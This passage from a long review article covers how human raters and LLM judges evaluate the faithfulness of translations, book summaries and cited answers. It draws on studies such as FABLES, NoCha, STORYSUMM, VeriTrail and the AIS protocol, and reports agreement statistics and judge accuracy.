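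The professionals distinguished the human translation from Microsoft's more clearly than the other evaluators did, and they agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.254 compared with 0.130).

### Showing the document and asking about it

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) now has people rate translations with the document in view. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) compared two WMT methods across eight language pairs and recommended the 2020 method, in which raters scored sentences within the whole document. Raters using this method agreed more on document scores but took up to 68% longer per segment. For its latest round, WMT (2026) planned to keep the document context and add screenshots for social media posts and the original video for speech.

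WMT also planned to show raters several translations of the same text at once. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten English–Japanese translations of each document, one of them by a professional translator. The human translation ranked fifth when raters saw one version at a time and third when they saw three or four. Comparing versions may help raters notice errors that are hard to see in a single translation, although the researchers don't report whether the change in rank was statistically significant.

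Raters can see a whole document and still give scores that don't reflect it. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) collected 18,420 ratings of English–Korean translations from ten professional translators, who marked errors and scored each segment (a sentence or paragraph) out of 100. A document's score was the average of its segment scores. Some segments appeared alone, some in a document translated by a single system, and some in a document combining several systems' translations, so that names, terms and tone could change partway through.

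The average scores were 85.6 for isolated segments, 86.1 for coherent documents and 86.9 for patched ones, and raters marked about the same number of errors in all three. But when Kim and colleagues showed people matched passages and asked which was the work of a single translator, they chose the coherent one 87.3% of the time. People could see the inconsistency but had no obvious place to record it on a form with one score per segment. Läubli and colleagues may have found a difference because their raters made one choice about the whole article. Kim and colleagues' result covers one language pair, and the patched documents don't test other context-dependent errors, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person.

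In the coherent documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.97 and the human translation scored 91.78, a statistical tie. This result meets Microsoft's 2018 definition of parity, this time with evaluators able to see the document, but the scores barely reflect how well the sentences fit together.

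## How much of the source document an evaluator needs

Models summarise contracts, reports and whole books as well as short texts like a shop's returns policy. Giving an evaluator the full text of a long document is slow and expensive, so many evaluators get only a few quotations or the passages that a search finds. Novels are a good test of what each extra portion of text adds, because the evidence for a claim may be in one sentence or spread over hundreds of pages.

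### Raters who had already read the book

Few research teams can afford to pay someone to read a novel just to check a summary of it. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this expense by recruiting 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. The researchers bought 26 of those books, most of them novels from 2023 or 2024, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process, each about three-quarters of an English word).

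Five models summarised the books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 self-contained claims. Readers labelled each claim about their book as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave reasons, and quoted evidence where they could. They had both their memory of the book and its full text, which they could search on screen. They rated 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, compared with 69% to 78% for the other four models.

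Each reader earned $200 for judging five summaries of a book, which took about 11 hours. The total cost was $5,200, or $40 a summary and about $1.65 a claim. These figures exclude the time spent reading the book. Second opinions are hard to get because they require another person who has already read the same book. Kim and colleagues found second readers for two books. The first and second readers agreed on 91.3% of the 115 claims they both judged, with a kappa of 0.62.

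### From no text to the whole book

The researchers then tested how much of the book an LLM judge needs. They used 723 claims about seven of the shorter books, 654 of them faithful and 69 unfaithful, and left out claims that were partly supported or unverifiable. GPT-4 Turbo judged each claim four times: with no text, with the reader's quotations, with five passages found by keyword search, and with the whole book. The five passages made up little more than 1% of an average book in this set. Claude 3 Opus judged the claims with the whole book only.

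Kim and colleagues reported an F1 score for each label. The counts in the last two columns are the only whole numbers that fit those scores.

| What the judge saw | F1, faithful | F1, unfaithful | Unfaithful claims flagged (of 69) | Faithful claims flagged (of 654) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.305 | 0.167 | 55 | 534 |
| Reader's quotations | 0.675 | 0.259 | 57 | 315 |
| Five retrieved passages | 0.779 | 0.249 | 41 | 219 |
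| Whole book | 0.932 | 0.386 | 28 | 48 |
| Whole book, Claude 3 Opus | 0.955 | 0.582 | 41 | 31 |
| *Reject every claim* | 0 | 0.174 | 69 | 654 |
| *Accept every claim* | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no text, GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse on unfaithful claims than a judge that rejects everything. Such a judge has a recall of 1 and a precision of 69/723, or 0.095, which gives an F1 of 0.174. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 80% of the unfaithful claims and 82% of the faithful ones, so it couldn't tell them apart. With the whole book, it scored 0.932 on faithful claims, which is lower than the 0.950 a judge would score by accepting everything.

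More text sharply reduced GPT-4 Turbo's false alarms, but the model also caught fewer unfaithful claims with the whole book than with the quotations. Recall exceeded the false-alarm rate by 34 percentage points with the quotations, 26 with the retrieved passages and 33 with the whole book. By this measure, GPT-4 Turbo told faithful claims from unfaithful ones no better with the whole book than with a few quoted lines. The whole book mainly moved it from rejecting claims by default to accepting them. Its flags were still more useful to anyone checking them, since 37% were correct with the whole book and only 15% with the quotations.

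People who knew the book chose the quotations to justify the right label, an advantage that most judges' evidence lacks. The quotations were worse than retrieved passages only for the faithful claims, though Kim and colleagues concluded that they were worse in general.

Claude 3 Opus did much better with the same books, with a gap of 55 points, but it still missed 28 of the 69 unfaithful claims. The choice of judge therefore mattered more than whether the judge had quotations or the whole book, although 69 claims is a small sample. About 75% of the unfaithful claims that the two whole-book judges accepted required combining evidence from different parts of the book, compared with 63% of all unfaithful claims.

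Checking claims against whole books cost $720 with GPT-4 Turbo and $1,070 with Claude 3 Opus, because the entire book had to be sent again for each claim. That came to $1.00 and $1.48 per claim, barely less than paying people who had already read the book.

### Why an accurate quotation can be too little

GPT-4 Turbo rejected almost half of the faithful claims when it saw only the readers' quotations, even though the quotations were relevant. Kim and colleagues found that the quotations often gave too little context for someone who hadn't read the book. For instance, a claim might name a character while the quoted sentence says only "she". *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a method for checking claims against long sources, addresses this by giving the judge the whole passage around any sentence the system selects from the original source.

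Other claims need more than the surrounding passage. Of 205 unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed, 39% concerned the state of a character or relationship, 32% an event and 11% a cause. One summary claimed that a man became a murder suspect because the killings were so meticulous. The reader rejected this because the man's abuse of his ex-girlfriend had made him a suspect. An accurate quotation could show that the police suspect him without showing why. States can also change during a book, so a passage from chapter 3 may show that two characters are enemies although they have become friends by chapter 20.

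The same thing happens with ordinary documents. Suppose the first page of the kettle shop's policy allows 90 days for returns, and the fourth page excludes anything that has held water. Even a careful evaluator who sees only the first page can't find the exclusion, and will accept the assistant's reply about the kettle.

Some claims are too broad to have a natural passage to quote. One reader in *FABLES* said that for claims about writing style, "an accurate citation would be the whole book".

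*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often a judge needs the whole book to check a claim about it. Its benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. People who had read the books wrote each pair, which consists of a true claim and a false one that differs from it as little as possible. A judge gets credit only for labeling both correctly, so guessing scores 25%. For a sample of 121 pairs, readers also recorded how much text was needed to settle them. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4%, a single longer passage was enough for 39.7%, and the remaining 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book. The share requiring the whole book may be lower for claims in a typical summary, since these writers were designing a test.

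On about 350 pairs that all the proprietary models attempted, GPT-4o's score rose with the amount of text it saw:

| Text shown to GPT-4o | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 28.9% |
| 25 excerpts | 46.5% |
| 50 excerpts | 51.0% |
| Whole book | 58.2% |

Most of the improvement came from fifty excerpts, roughly a seventh of an average book. Giving GPT-4o the whole book added another seven points, but it still got four pairs in ten wrong. In a separate check, human readers labelled 97.4% of individual claims correctly.

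### Claims about what never happens

One summary in *FABLES* claimed that a character called Patricia discovers that June has sold her daughter's manuscript and confronts her. The reader rejected the claim because "Patricia never confronts June." No single passage in the book shows this, since the confrontation could take place in another chapter. An evaluator who has only an excerpt without a confrontation therefore can't tell whether the claim is true.

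If the summary had instead claimed that Patricia never confronts June, one passage could refute it but only the whole book could support it. Claims that someone can't do something are similar, because one failed attempt doesn't rule out success later. In an example on the NoCha project page, a character is unable to work out what type of portal a key opens. She fails because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning, and an evaluator who read only the scenes in which she studies it could easily miss this.

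A search that finds no support for a claim is some evidence that the claim is unfaithful, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search is. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are unfaithful because they describe events that never happen, and a search finds the supporting passage for 80% of the 90 faithful claims. It will find no support for 28 claims, 10 unfaithful and 18 faithful. A judge that rejects all 28 has perfect recall, but nearly two-thirds of its flags are false. For half the flags to be correct, the search would have to find support for about 89% of the faithful claims.

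*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests whether models can identify when a missing record justifies the answer "no". Under its rule, "no" requires evidence that is complete for the exact scope of the question. If the evidence is partial, or complete only for another person or period, the answer is "unknown". For example, if the shop's assistant tells the kettle customer, "You haven't returned anything before," her complete returns history could support that claim, but a list of her last five orders couldn't, even if it showed no returns.

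Judges also need instructions for handling claims that the evidence doesn't mention. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks a model's encyclopedic knowledge, uses three verdicts: supported, refuted and insufficient. Its prompt forbids the judge from treating a missing mention as a refutation, because a judge without that rule confuses the two and overcounts false claims. The rule makes sense for factuality, since the evidence is only a sample of what is known about the world. For faithfulness, a missing mention means that the claim is unsupported, provided the judge has the whole source. If the judge has only an excerpt, "insufficient" may just mean that it needs more text.

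Human raters face the same difficulty when someone else selects their reading. Metropolitansky and Larson had people check 560 claims from AI-written answers about the news. The model had drawn on 1,479 articles, but to avoid overloading the raters, they showed them only the nine or ten articles associated with each claim. One of the researchers checked the same claims against the full collection and found that 13% required articles the raters hadn't been shown. Raters following their instructions would have had to mark many of those claims as lacking evidence, even if the full collection supported them.

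### Newer judges and longer documents

The *FABLES* and NoCha judges date from 2024, and models have since become much better at using long inputs, but cutting a document short still makes judgments much less accurate. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared two small hallucination detectors, one that reads up to 32,000 tokens and one that reads up to 8,000, on 337 responses about documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. The researchers had inserted hallucinations into half of the responses. The detector with the longer limit found 55% of the hallucinated content, and the other found 6%. The short-limit detector was slightly better on short documents, so the missing text most likely explains its failure on long ones. When text was missing, this detector accepted nearly everything, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had rejected nearly everything.

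However, giving an evaluator the full text doesn't always work better than retrieval. Metropolitansky and Larson generated new summaries of 22 *FABLES* books and tested several methods on 734 claims from those summaries. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the book didn't fully support it.

| What the judge saw | Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book | GPT-4.1 Mini | 17.7% | 1.3% | 58.2% |
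| Whole book | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.2% | 9.7% | 60.8% |
| 15 retrieved passages | GPT-4o | 69.8% | 16.7% | 76.5% |
| Stepwise tracing, quick to reject | GPT-4o | 86.5% | 17.2% | 84.6% |
| Stepwise tracing, slow to reject | GPT-4o | 70.8% | 3.6% | 83.6% |

The model wrote the summaries by summarising sections of the book and then merging the results in stages. VeriTrail, the tracing method, starts from the material that fed into the final summary and works back through these stages towards the book, selecting relevant sentences and giving a verdict at each one. The quick version rejects a claim after one unfavourable verdict and the slow version after three in a row. Unlike the other methods, both versions have access to the intermediate summaries.

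The two whole-book judges accepted most unfaithful claims, as GPT-4 Turbo had. But comparing them with retrieval doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the judges are also different models. Gemini 1.5 Pro had already scored ten points below GPT-4o on NoCha with whole books, and GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model. The researchers also reported the retrieval result for whichever number of passages worked best on these claims.

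In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested each model with three kinds of access to the source, although the task was answering questions about novels rather than checking claims. The English novels averaged over 250,000 tokens, and the researchers removed questions that leading models could answer without the book. Each model answered from the whole text, from a single search that returned three short passages, or from up to eight searches of its own.

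| Model | One search | Up to eight searches | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |

Having the whole book helped the two stronger models a lot but made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 Mini, which may be why GPT-4.1 Mini did so poorly as a whole-book judge in the VeriTrail test. Whether retrieval still does worse than full text therefore depends on how well the judge handles long inputs. It also depends on the quality of the retrieval, and three short passages are a weak baseline.

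Better retrieval can narrow the gap. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding*, gave a system a summary of the whole book as well as ten retrieved passages. On NoCha's public pairs, Qwen2.5-72B scored 41.3% with ordinary retrieval, 49.2% when the summary guided the search, and 52.4% when the model could also read the summary while judging. With the summary alone, it scored 31.7%. The scores imply a set of 63 pairs, so the total gain is seven pairs. The public pairs are also about classic novels, which the model had probably seen in training.

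*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) combines both views by checking each claim against overlapping sections of the text and then against the whole text, with the first result as a guide. The rationale is that a single pass over everything can overwhelm a judge, while section-by-section checks can miss evidence elsewhere. Training also helped in *CLIPPER* (2025), which used 19,000 synthetic claims about books to train open models. The best one improved from 28% to 76% on the project's own claim-checking test.

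GPT-4o had the best balanced accuracy in the VeriTrail test, about 85%. It is now an old model, so a current judge would probably do better on the same books. Much longer inputs remain difficult. In *CorpusQA* (2026), which asks questions that require analysing a whole collection of documents, GPT-5 scored 82.0% at 128,000 tokens, but the best score at a million tokens was 50.7%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did well on the basic tasks, but performance fell sharply as the tasks got harder. A document that fits within a judge's input limit may still be too long for the judge to check a difficult claim against it reliably.

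## Errors that remain when evaluators have the whole source

Evaluators who have the source still miss many of the errors that can't be detected without it, even when the source takes only a few minutes to read. Both people and models overlook details. People also disagree about how much a faithful text may add, and models sometimes rely on what they learned in training instead of the document in the prompt.

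### Raters who read the whole story

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) used 32 amateur stories from Reddit, most less than a page long. GPT and Claude models wrote 96 summaries, three per story, and every evaluator had the full story. Raters judged whether a summary misrepresented the story or added unsupported details, and ignored commentary on the story's themes.

The researchers first compared workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small paid tasks, with workers from Upwork, where clients hire freelancers. Four workers from each site rated the summaries, and a summary counted as faithful if at least three of the four judged it faithful. The Mechanical Turk workers found 97% of the summaries faithful, the Upwork workers found 64%, and the researchers found 45% when they did the task themselves. Everyone had the same stories, so the differences came from the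 readers. A team that had hired only on Mechanical Turk would have concluded that the models hardly ever made mistakes.

Next, three Upwork workers labelled every sentence and explained each objection. At least two of them flagged the same sentence in 35 of the 96 summaries, and those summaries counted as unfaithful. The sentence labels had a kappa of 0.85, high enough that many researchers would have treated them as ground truth. Subbiah and colleagues still suspected that the workers had missed errors, so they tried two more protocols.

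In the expert protocol, three of the researchers labelled each summary as a whole. All three initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries, and they discussed the rest until they settled on a label. In the other protocol, GPT-4 listed several possible errors in each summary. Three new Upwork workers wrote why they agreed or disagreed with each suggestion and labelled the summary.

The researchers then merged the results. They accepted every error that the sentence raters or the experts had found, and checked by hand the errors that the GPT-4-assisted raters had found. The merged labels mark 60 of the 96 summaries as unfaithful.

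| Protocol | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) | Faithful summaries flagged (of 36) | Found by this protocol alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels | 35 | 0 | 2 |
| Experts | 43 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 | 6 |

The two zeros follow from the merging rule and don't show that those raters never raised a false alarm. Since each protocol found errors that the others missed, 60 is probably still an undercount.

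The sentence raters agreed with each other far more than the GPT-4-assisted raters did (a kappa of 0.85 against 0.23), but they found fewer of the unfaithful summaries. Part of the gap in kappa comes from rating sentences instead of whole summaries. Still, the three sentence raters agreed almost perfectly while missing 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, presumably because they skimmed over the same details.

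Many of these errors are obvious once someone points them out. In one story, the narrator invites a woman to be his valentine, kills her and serves her heart for dinner. A summary described him as someone who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, and the sentence raters did not flag it. In another summary, a man turns a woman down and calls her a "Karen", but in the story his husband calls her that. Only the GPT-4-assisted raters caught this error. The 20 summaries that every protocol flagged tended to get a main event wrong, while the errors in the other 40 more often involved a small detail or a double meaning.

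GPT-4's suggestions also led raters to see errors that weren't there, with a false-alarm rate of 42%. One summary called a character a victim of a curse. GPT-4 flagged this as an error, and the raters agreed because the curse was technically aimed at her father. But the character suffers under it too and says it condemned her to her present life. Suggestions like these are useful for finding possible errors if someone checks each one against the story.

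### Passing a summary that is mostly right

Many benchmarks have a single label for each summary. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* tests whether raters apply that rule or call a summary faithful when most of its sentences are supported.

The researchers had five open-weight LLM judges label every sentence as 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful), then took the minimum and the mean of the labels for each summary. The minimum follows the strict rule because it is 1 only if every sentence is faithful. The mean gives partial credit. For example, a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. The researchers then measured how well each number correlated with the benchmark's label.

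If the raters were strict and the judge perfect, the minimum would match the labels exactly, for a correlation of 1. The mean's correlation would be nearly as high, at 0.95 for three-sentence summaries in which each sentence has a 90% chance of being faithful. The difference being tested is therefore fairly small, and judge errors can reverse it. One false flag in a faithful three-sentence summary lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean by only a third.

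The researchers calculated how high a judge's error rate could be before the mean would win even with strict raters. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On the other two benchmarks, no error rate below 50% would make the mean win. They labelled the sentences of 25 summaries per benchmark by hand and found that every judge had an error rate below the limit. The calculation assumes that judges are equally likely to err on faithful and unfaithful sentences, although the prompt told them to reject when in doubt.

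| Benchmark | Minimum | Mean | Judges for which the mean did better | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 |

The correlations in the table are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge. The last column comes from a manual check of summaries that the benchmark labels as faithful even though all five judges flagged a sentence. An annotator reread up to 25 of these per benchmark and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as unfaithful. The labels therefore miss real errors, but how many varies widely by benchmark. Summaries flagged by all five judges make up 2% of those labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN and 40% in AggreFact-Other.

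The correlations are weaker evidence about how raters think, because the two benchmarks with a clear result also have the most awkward data. HaluEval pairs a news dataset's reference summaries with hallucinated versions from ChatGPT, so its labels mostly record where a summary came from. Reference summaries often contain unsupported facts, as Maynez and colleagues found with the BBC's. In AggreFact-Other, over half of the hand-checked sentences were fragments, and only 4% of the hand-checked summaries mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences, which is the only case where the minimum and the mean can differ.

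On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, most of the differences are well within the margin of error, so they don't show whether the raters were averaging. In the researchers' simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

The researchers found the same pattern within single sentences. Using two datasets in which people had labelled each sentence, they split each sentence into about five claims and had the judges check every claim. The mean did better for all five judges on both datasets. However, a manual check of 20 sentences that people had passed but all five judges had faulted confirmed an error in only nine, so false flags may explain part of the result.

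Even if the mean had a solid lead, that wouldn't show that raters knowingly forgive errors. A rater who applies the strict rule but overlooks each unsupported sentence half the time will pass half of the summaries with one such sentence, a quarter of those with two and an eighth of those with three. Their labels will track the share of supported sentences, much as if they were averaging. Given the story experiment, raters seem at least as likely to miss errors as to forgive them. Labelling smaller units, as the LongEval guidelines for human evaluation recommend, should help with both problems, although the Upwork workers labelled every sentence and still missed many errors.

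The raters' labels are a poor standard for choosing a judge, because a judge that catches an error the raters missed is marked wrong.

### How much outside knowledge a faithful text may use

Raters can also find the same evidence and disagree about what it supports. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, which says that he was the youngest person to wear a green jacket and later collected his sixth. A summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans will read this as a paraphrase because they know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, but other readers can't infer the six wins from the article.

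The "According to P" test of Rashkin and colleagues lets an ordinary listener decide how much outside knowledge is acceptable. Ding and colleagues object that real raters differ in culture and expertise, and that instructions rarely specify how much of their own knowledge they may use. They label a sentence Out-Dependent if the document supports it only with the help of outside knowledge.

The two annotators could search the web and had to cite a reliable page for every sentence they marked as Out-Dependent. Another person can therefore check the evidence for that label instead of relying on a rater's sense of what everyone knows.

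The measured error rate depends heavily on whether Out-Dependent sentences count as unfaithful, which many rating instructions don't specify. Across 2,044 sentences by several models, about 14% were unfaithful and another 8% were Out-Dependent, so a strict rater would report 22% and a lenient one 14%. For GPT-5, roughly 6% of sentences were clearly unfaithful and 15% were uncertain, most of them Out-Dependent. Its error rate could be 6%, or 21% if all the uncertain sentences count as errors.

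Agreement among raters can hide an error, because they may all accept a detail that the source doesn't state. Ding and colleagues took their documents from FaithBench, an earlier benchmark whose annotators had all accepted a summary that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the article said only that it was the prize's 46th year.

Instructions that cover outside knowledge differ. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, a study of whether LLM judges favour their own outputs, told raters to accept anything they could easily infer from the source through common sense. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, tested a question-answering system for the Danish National Encyclopedia and told their judge to treat any claim without explicit support as unsupported. The kettle assistant's remark about vinegar fails under the second rule, but whether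 it passes under the first depends on whether the rater thinks descaling a kettle is common sense.

### Low agreement when nearly everything passes

Hussain and Nielbo also had three people rate 100 of the encyclopedia system's answers from 1 to 5. The raters' agreement (alpha) was 0.50 on whether the answer addressed the question and 0.60 on the quality of the retrieved passages, but only 0.01 on faithfulness. The average faithfulness rating was 4.78.

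Hussain and Nielbo attribute this to a ceiling effect. If nearly every rating is a 5, chance would produce hardly any disagreement, so a few stray 4s are enough to bring alpha down to zero. But they overstate the effect when they add that even perfectly consistent raters would score about zero. Suppose two raters each give a 5 to 95 answers and a 4 to the other five. Alpha is 1 if they give the 4s to the same five answers, but about −0.05 if they give them to five different answers, even though they then agree on 90% of the answers.

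An alpha of 0.01 suggests that the raters didn't agree on which answers were less faithful. It doesn't mean that they were careless or that the answers were bad. Their average ratings correlated at 0.59 with the LLM judge's scores, so the ratings weren't pure noise.

The same thing happened in a much larger set of ratings. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had three trained raters assess each of 5,364 outputs from nine models:

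| Quality | All three raters agreed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 83% | 0.15 |
| Helpfulness | 68% | 0.47 |

Raters agreed more often on faithfulness, yet alpha was much lower because so many ratings were high. The raters were paying attention, since they got over 97% of the planted test items right. On a sample that experts also rated, 92% of the raters' faithfulness ratings fell within the range of the experts' ratings, but the correlation between the two groups' averages was only 0.21. When most outputs deserve top marks, a rater who always gives top marks will usually be right. To test whether raters can spot unfaithful outputs, researchers need a sample with enough unfaithful outputs to measure recall.

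### Judges that neglect the supplied text

LLM judges fail in some of the same ways. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, which contains 2,000 pairs of responses to prompts that come with context. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better response in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The best of the 18 models tested, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55%. The pairs cover refusals, completeness and conciseness as well as faithfulness, so the score doesn't show how many of the errors were about faithfulness.

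Later work has built on ContextualJudgeBench without settling that question. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses 1,600 of the benchmark's pairs for training and adds 1,220 new ones about law. Only 169 of the new pairs mainly concern faithfulness, while 957 concern whether the model should have answered at all. The researchers also left out the benchmark's test examples of more than 4,096 tokens, which removed the longest sources.

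Other studies from 2026 isolate particular failures. In *Judging Against the Reference*, the researchers replaced the correct answer in a grading key with a wrong one of the same type, then asked judges to grade by the key. Half of the answers matched the key, so guessing would score 50%. On science questions, with the replacement drawn at random, the judges' accuracy was:

| Judge | Original key | Replaced key |
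|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Judges usually erred by rejecting answers that matched the replaced key. Some of the random replacements were absurd, such as a non-footballer as the answer to a question about goalkeepers, but GPT-4o still fell to 77.1% when the replacements were plausible.

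A firmer instruction to follow the key reduced GPT-4o's drop on the random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. The researchers conclude that larger models are no safer, which fits the results within each model family. But GPT-5's drop was at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets, so the problem seems largely solved in some newer models, at least for short answers.

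Judges were most likely to override the key on facts that never change and least likely on facts that change quickly. In the kettle example, a judge has no prior belief about when the parcel arrived, so it would probably accept the order lookup. It may well have a prior belief about whether shops take back used kettles, and could reject the returns claim even though it can read the policy.

Adding material to the source can also cause errors. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge a correct reference summary alongside a news article undid most of the benefit of having the article. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped. This may be because a reference answer contains everything needed to grade a short question, whereas a summary leaves out most of the article, so a judge that relies on the summary may fault accurate details it doesn't mention.

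Judges also overlook errors. Those that read whole books accepted most unfaithful claims, but length can't be the only cause, because Subbiah and colleagues found the same problem with short stories. With the full story in the prompt, Claude 3 caught 5 of the 60 unfaithful summaries and GPT-4 caught 21. GPT-4 caught only 5 when asked to reason before answering. It caught 35 when each summary was split into claims and checked one claim at a time, as in *FABLES*, but it also wrongly flagged 10 of the 36 faithful summaries.

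The judges' apparent accuracy also depended on how complete the reference labels were. The claim-by-claim method had a balanced accuracy of 67% against the sentence raters' labels, close to the experts' 69%. Against the merged labels, it scored 65% and the experts 86%. The merged labels favor the experts because they include everything the experts flagged. Still, a researcher with only the sentence raters' labels could have concluded that the judge was as good as an expert.

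Newer judges are better, but Ding and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught only 68% of clearly unfaithful summary sentences when given the source, and 39% of its flags were false. GPT-5 and the other general-purpose models tested also tended to pass Out-Dependent sentences as faithful. Ding and colleagues suggest that these judges fail to detect when they are using their own knowledge.

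## Cited sources and attribution benchmarks

Attribution is the link between a claim and the source said to support it, and an evaluator must see the source to judge that link. If the kettle assistant cites the returns policy for its claim about the 90 days, an evaluator can check the claim against the policy instead of reading everything the assistant retrieved. But the model that wrote the claim also chose the citation, so it partly determines what the evaluator sees, and a bad choice can make a faithful claim look unsupported.

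### What counts as the source

Suppose the assistant writes, "Your kettle arrived on 2 June, so you have until 31 August to return it," and cites only the returns policy, which doesn't contain the delivery date. An evaluator who sees only the cited policy should mark the sentence as partly supported, while one who sees everything the assistant retrieved, including the delivery date, should mark it as fully supported. Both judgments are right, because the first is about the citation, which is incomplete, and the second is about the sentence, which is faithful to what the assistant retrieved.

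Benchmarks differ in how much text they treat as the source. Rashkin and colleagues used four datasets, whose sources were a single Wikipedia sentence, a passage, a whole news article, or a table with its titles. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used cited passages of about 500 to 1,000 characters. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checked claims against the whole web page behind each citation. The FACTS grounding test needs no citations because it supplies the document.

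When the source is very narrow, replies written by people can score far lower than a model's. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations about encyclopedia topics, Rashkin and colleagues' raters found that the supplied sentence fully supported only 15.6% of the replies people had written, compared with 92.4% of those from a model trained to stick closely to that sentence. The people presumably drew on other things they had read or already knew.

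### Two questions, with the source hidden for the first

Rashkin and colleagues call their protocol Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. It has two stages:

1. The rater sees the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and says whether all of the information is understandable. If it isn't, the rating ends there.
2. The rater sees the source and says whether it fully supports all of the information. To decide, they use the "According to P" test. One altered detail, or one missing piece of context that makes the output misleading, is enough for a "no".

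Raters can also flag an item that nobody could judge, for example because the text is corrupted or understanding the source takes expert knowledge. Five people rate each item, and the majority answer counts.

Rashkin and colleagues hide the source in the first stage because people are used to making sense of what others say. A reader who can see an article about George Harrison will assume that "he was 25 years old" refers to Harrison, even if nothing in the conversation says so. The researchers found that raters were strict about unclear wording only when they couldn't use the source to interpret it. Withholding the source helps here because raters are judging what the output means on its own.

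The AIS score covers only outputs that passed the first stage, so it can overstate the performance of a model that is often unintelligible. On QReCC, a set of conversational questions, one small model scored 82.6% before the researchers trained it for the task and 87.9% afterwards. But raters could understand only 43% of its outputs before training, compared with 99% afterwards. The share of outputs that were both understandable and supported therefore rose from about 36% to 87%.

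The researchers trained nine full-time annotators to do the rating. The table shows how well the annotators agreed with each other and, for two datasets, with expert labels that two of the researchers settled on for 50 examples from each. All figures are Krippendorff's alpha.

| Dataset | Raters, understandable | Raters, supported | With experts, understandable | With experts, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
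| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 0.46 | 0.69 | −0.04 | 0.61 |
| QReCC answers | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia replies | 0.60 | 0.79 | – | – |
| ToTTo table descriptions | 0.84 | 0.74 | – | – |

Agreement on support was far higher than the alphas of 0.01 and 0.15 that other teams obtained for faithfulness. Training, simple yes-or-no questions and the choice of sample probably all helped. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately chose models of very different quality, including one that answered without seeing the document, so raters had plenty of unsupported outputs to agree on.

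On QReCC, raters agreed almost perfectly with each other about whether answers were understandable, but only moderately with the experts. On the news summaries, their agreement with the experts about this was no better than chance. The experts tended to be stricter. Most disagreements about support on QReCC arose because the answer gave a person's full name while the document used only a surname, or the reverse. Someone who already knows of John Mayer will see no ambiguity in "Mayer", so outside knowledge affects this judgment too.

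### Labelling from scratch or correcting a judge

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation asked teams to build systems that answer a question from retrieved passages and cite passages for each sentence. The questions came from Bing search logs and needed long answers.

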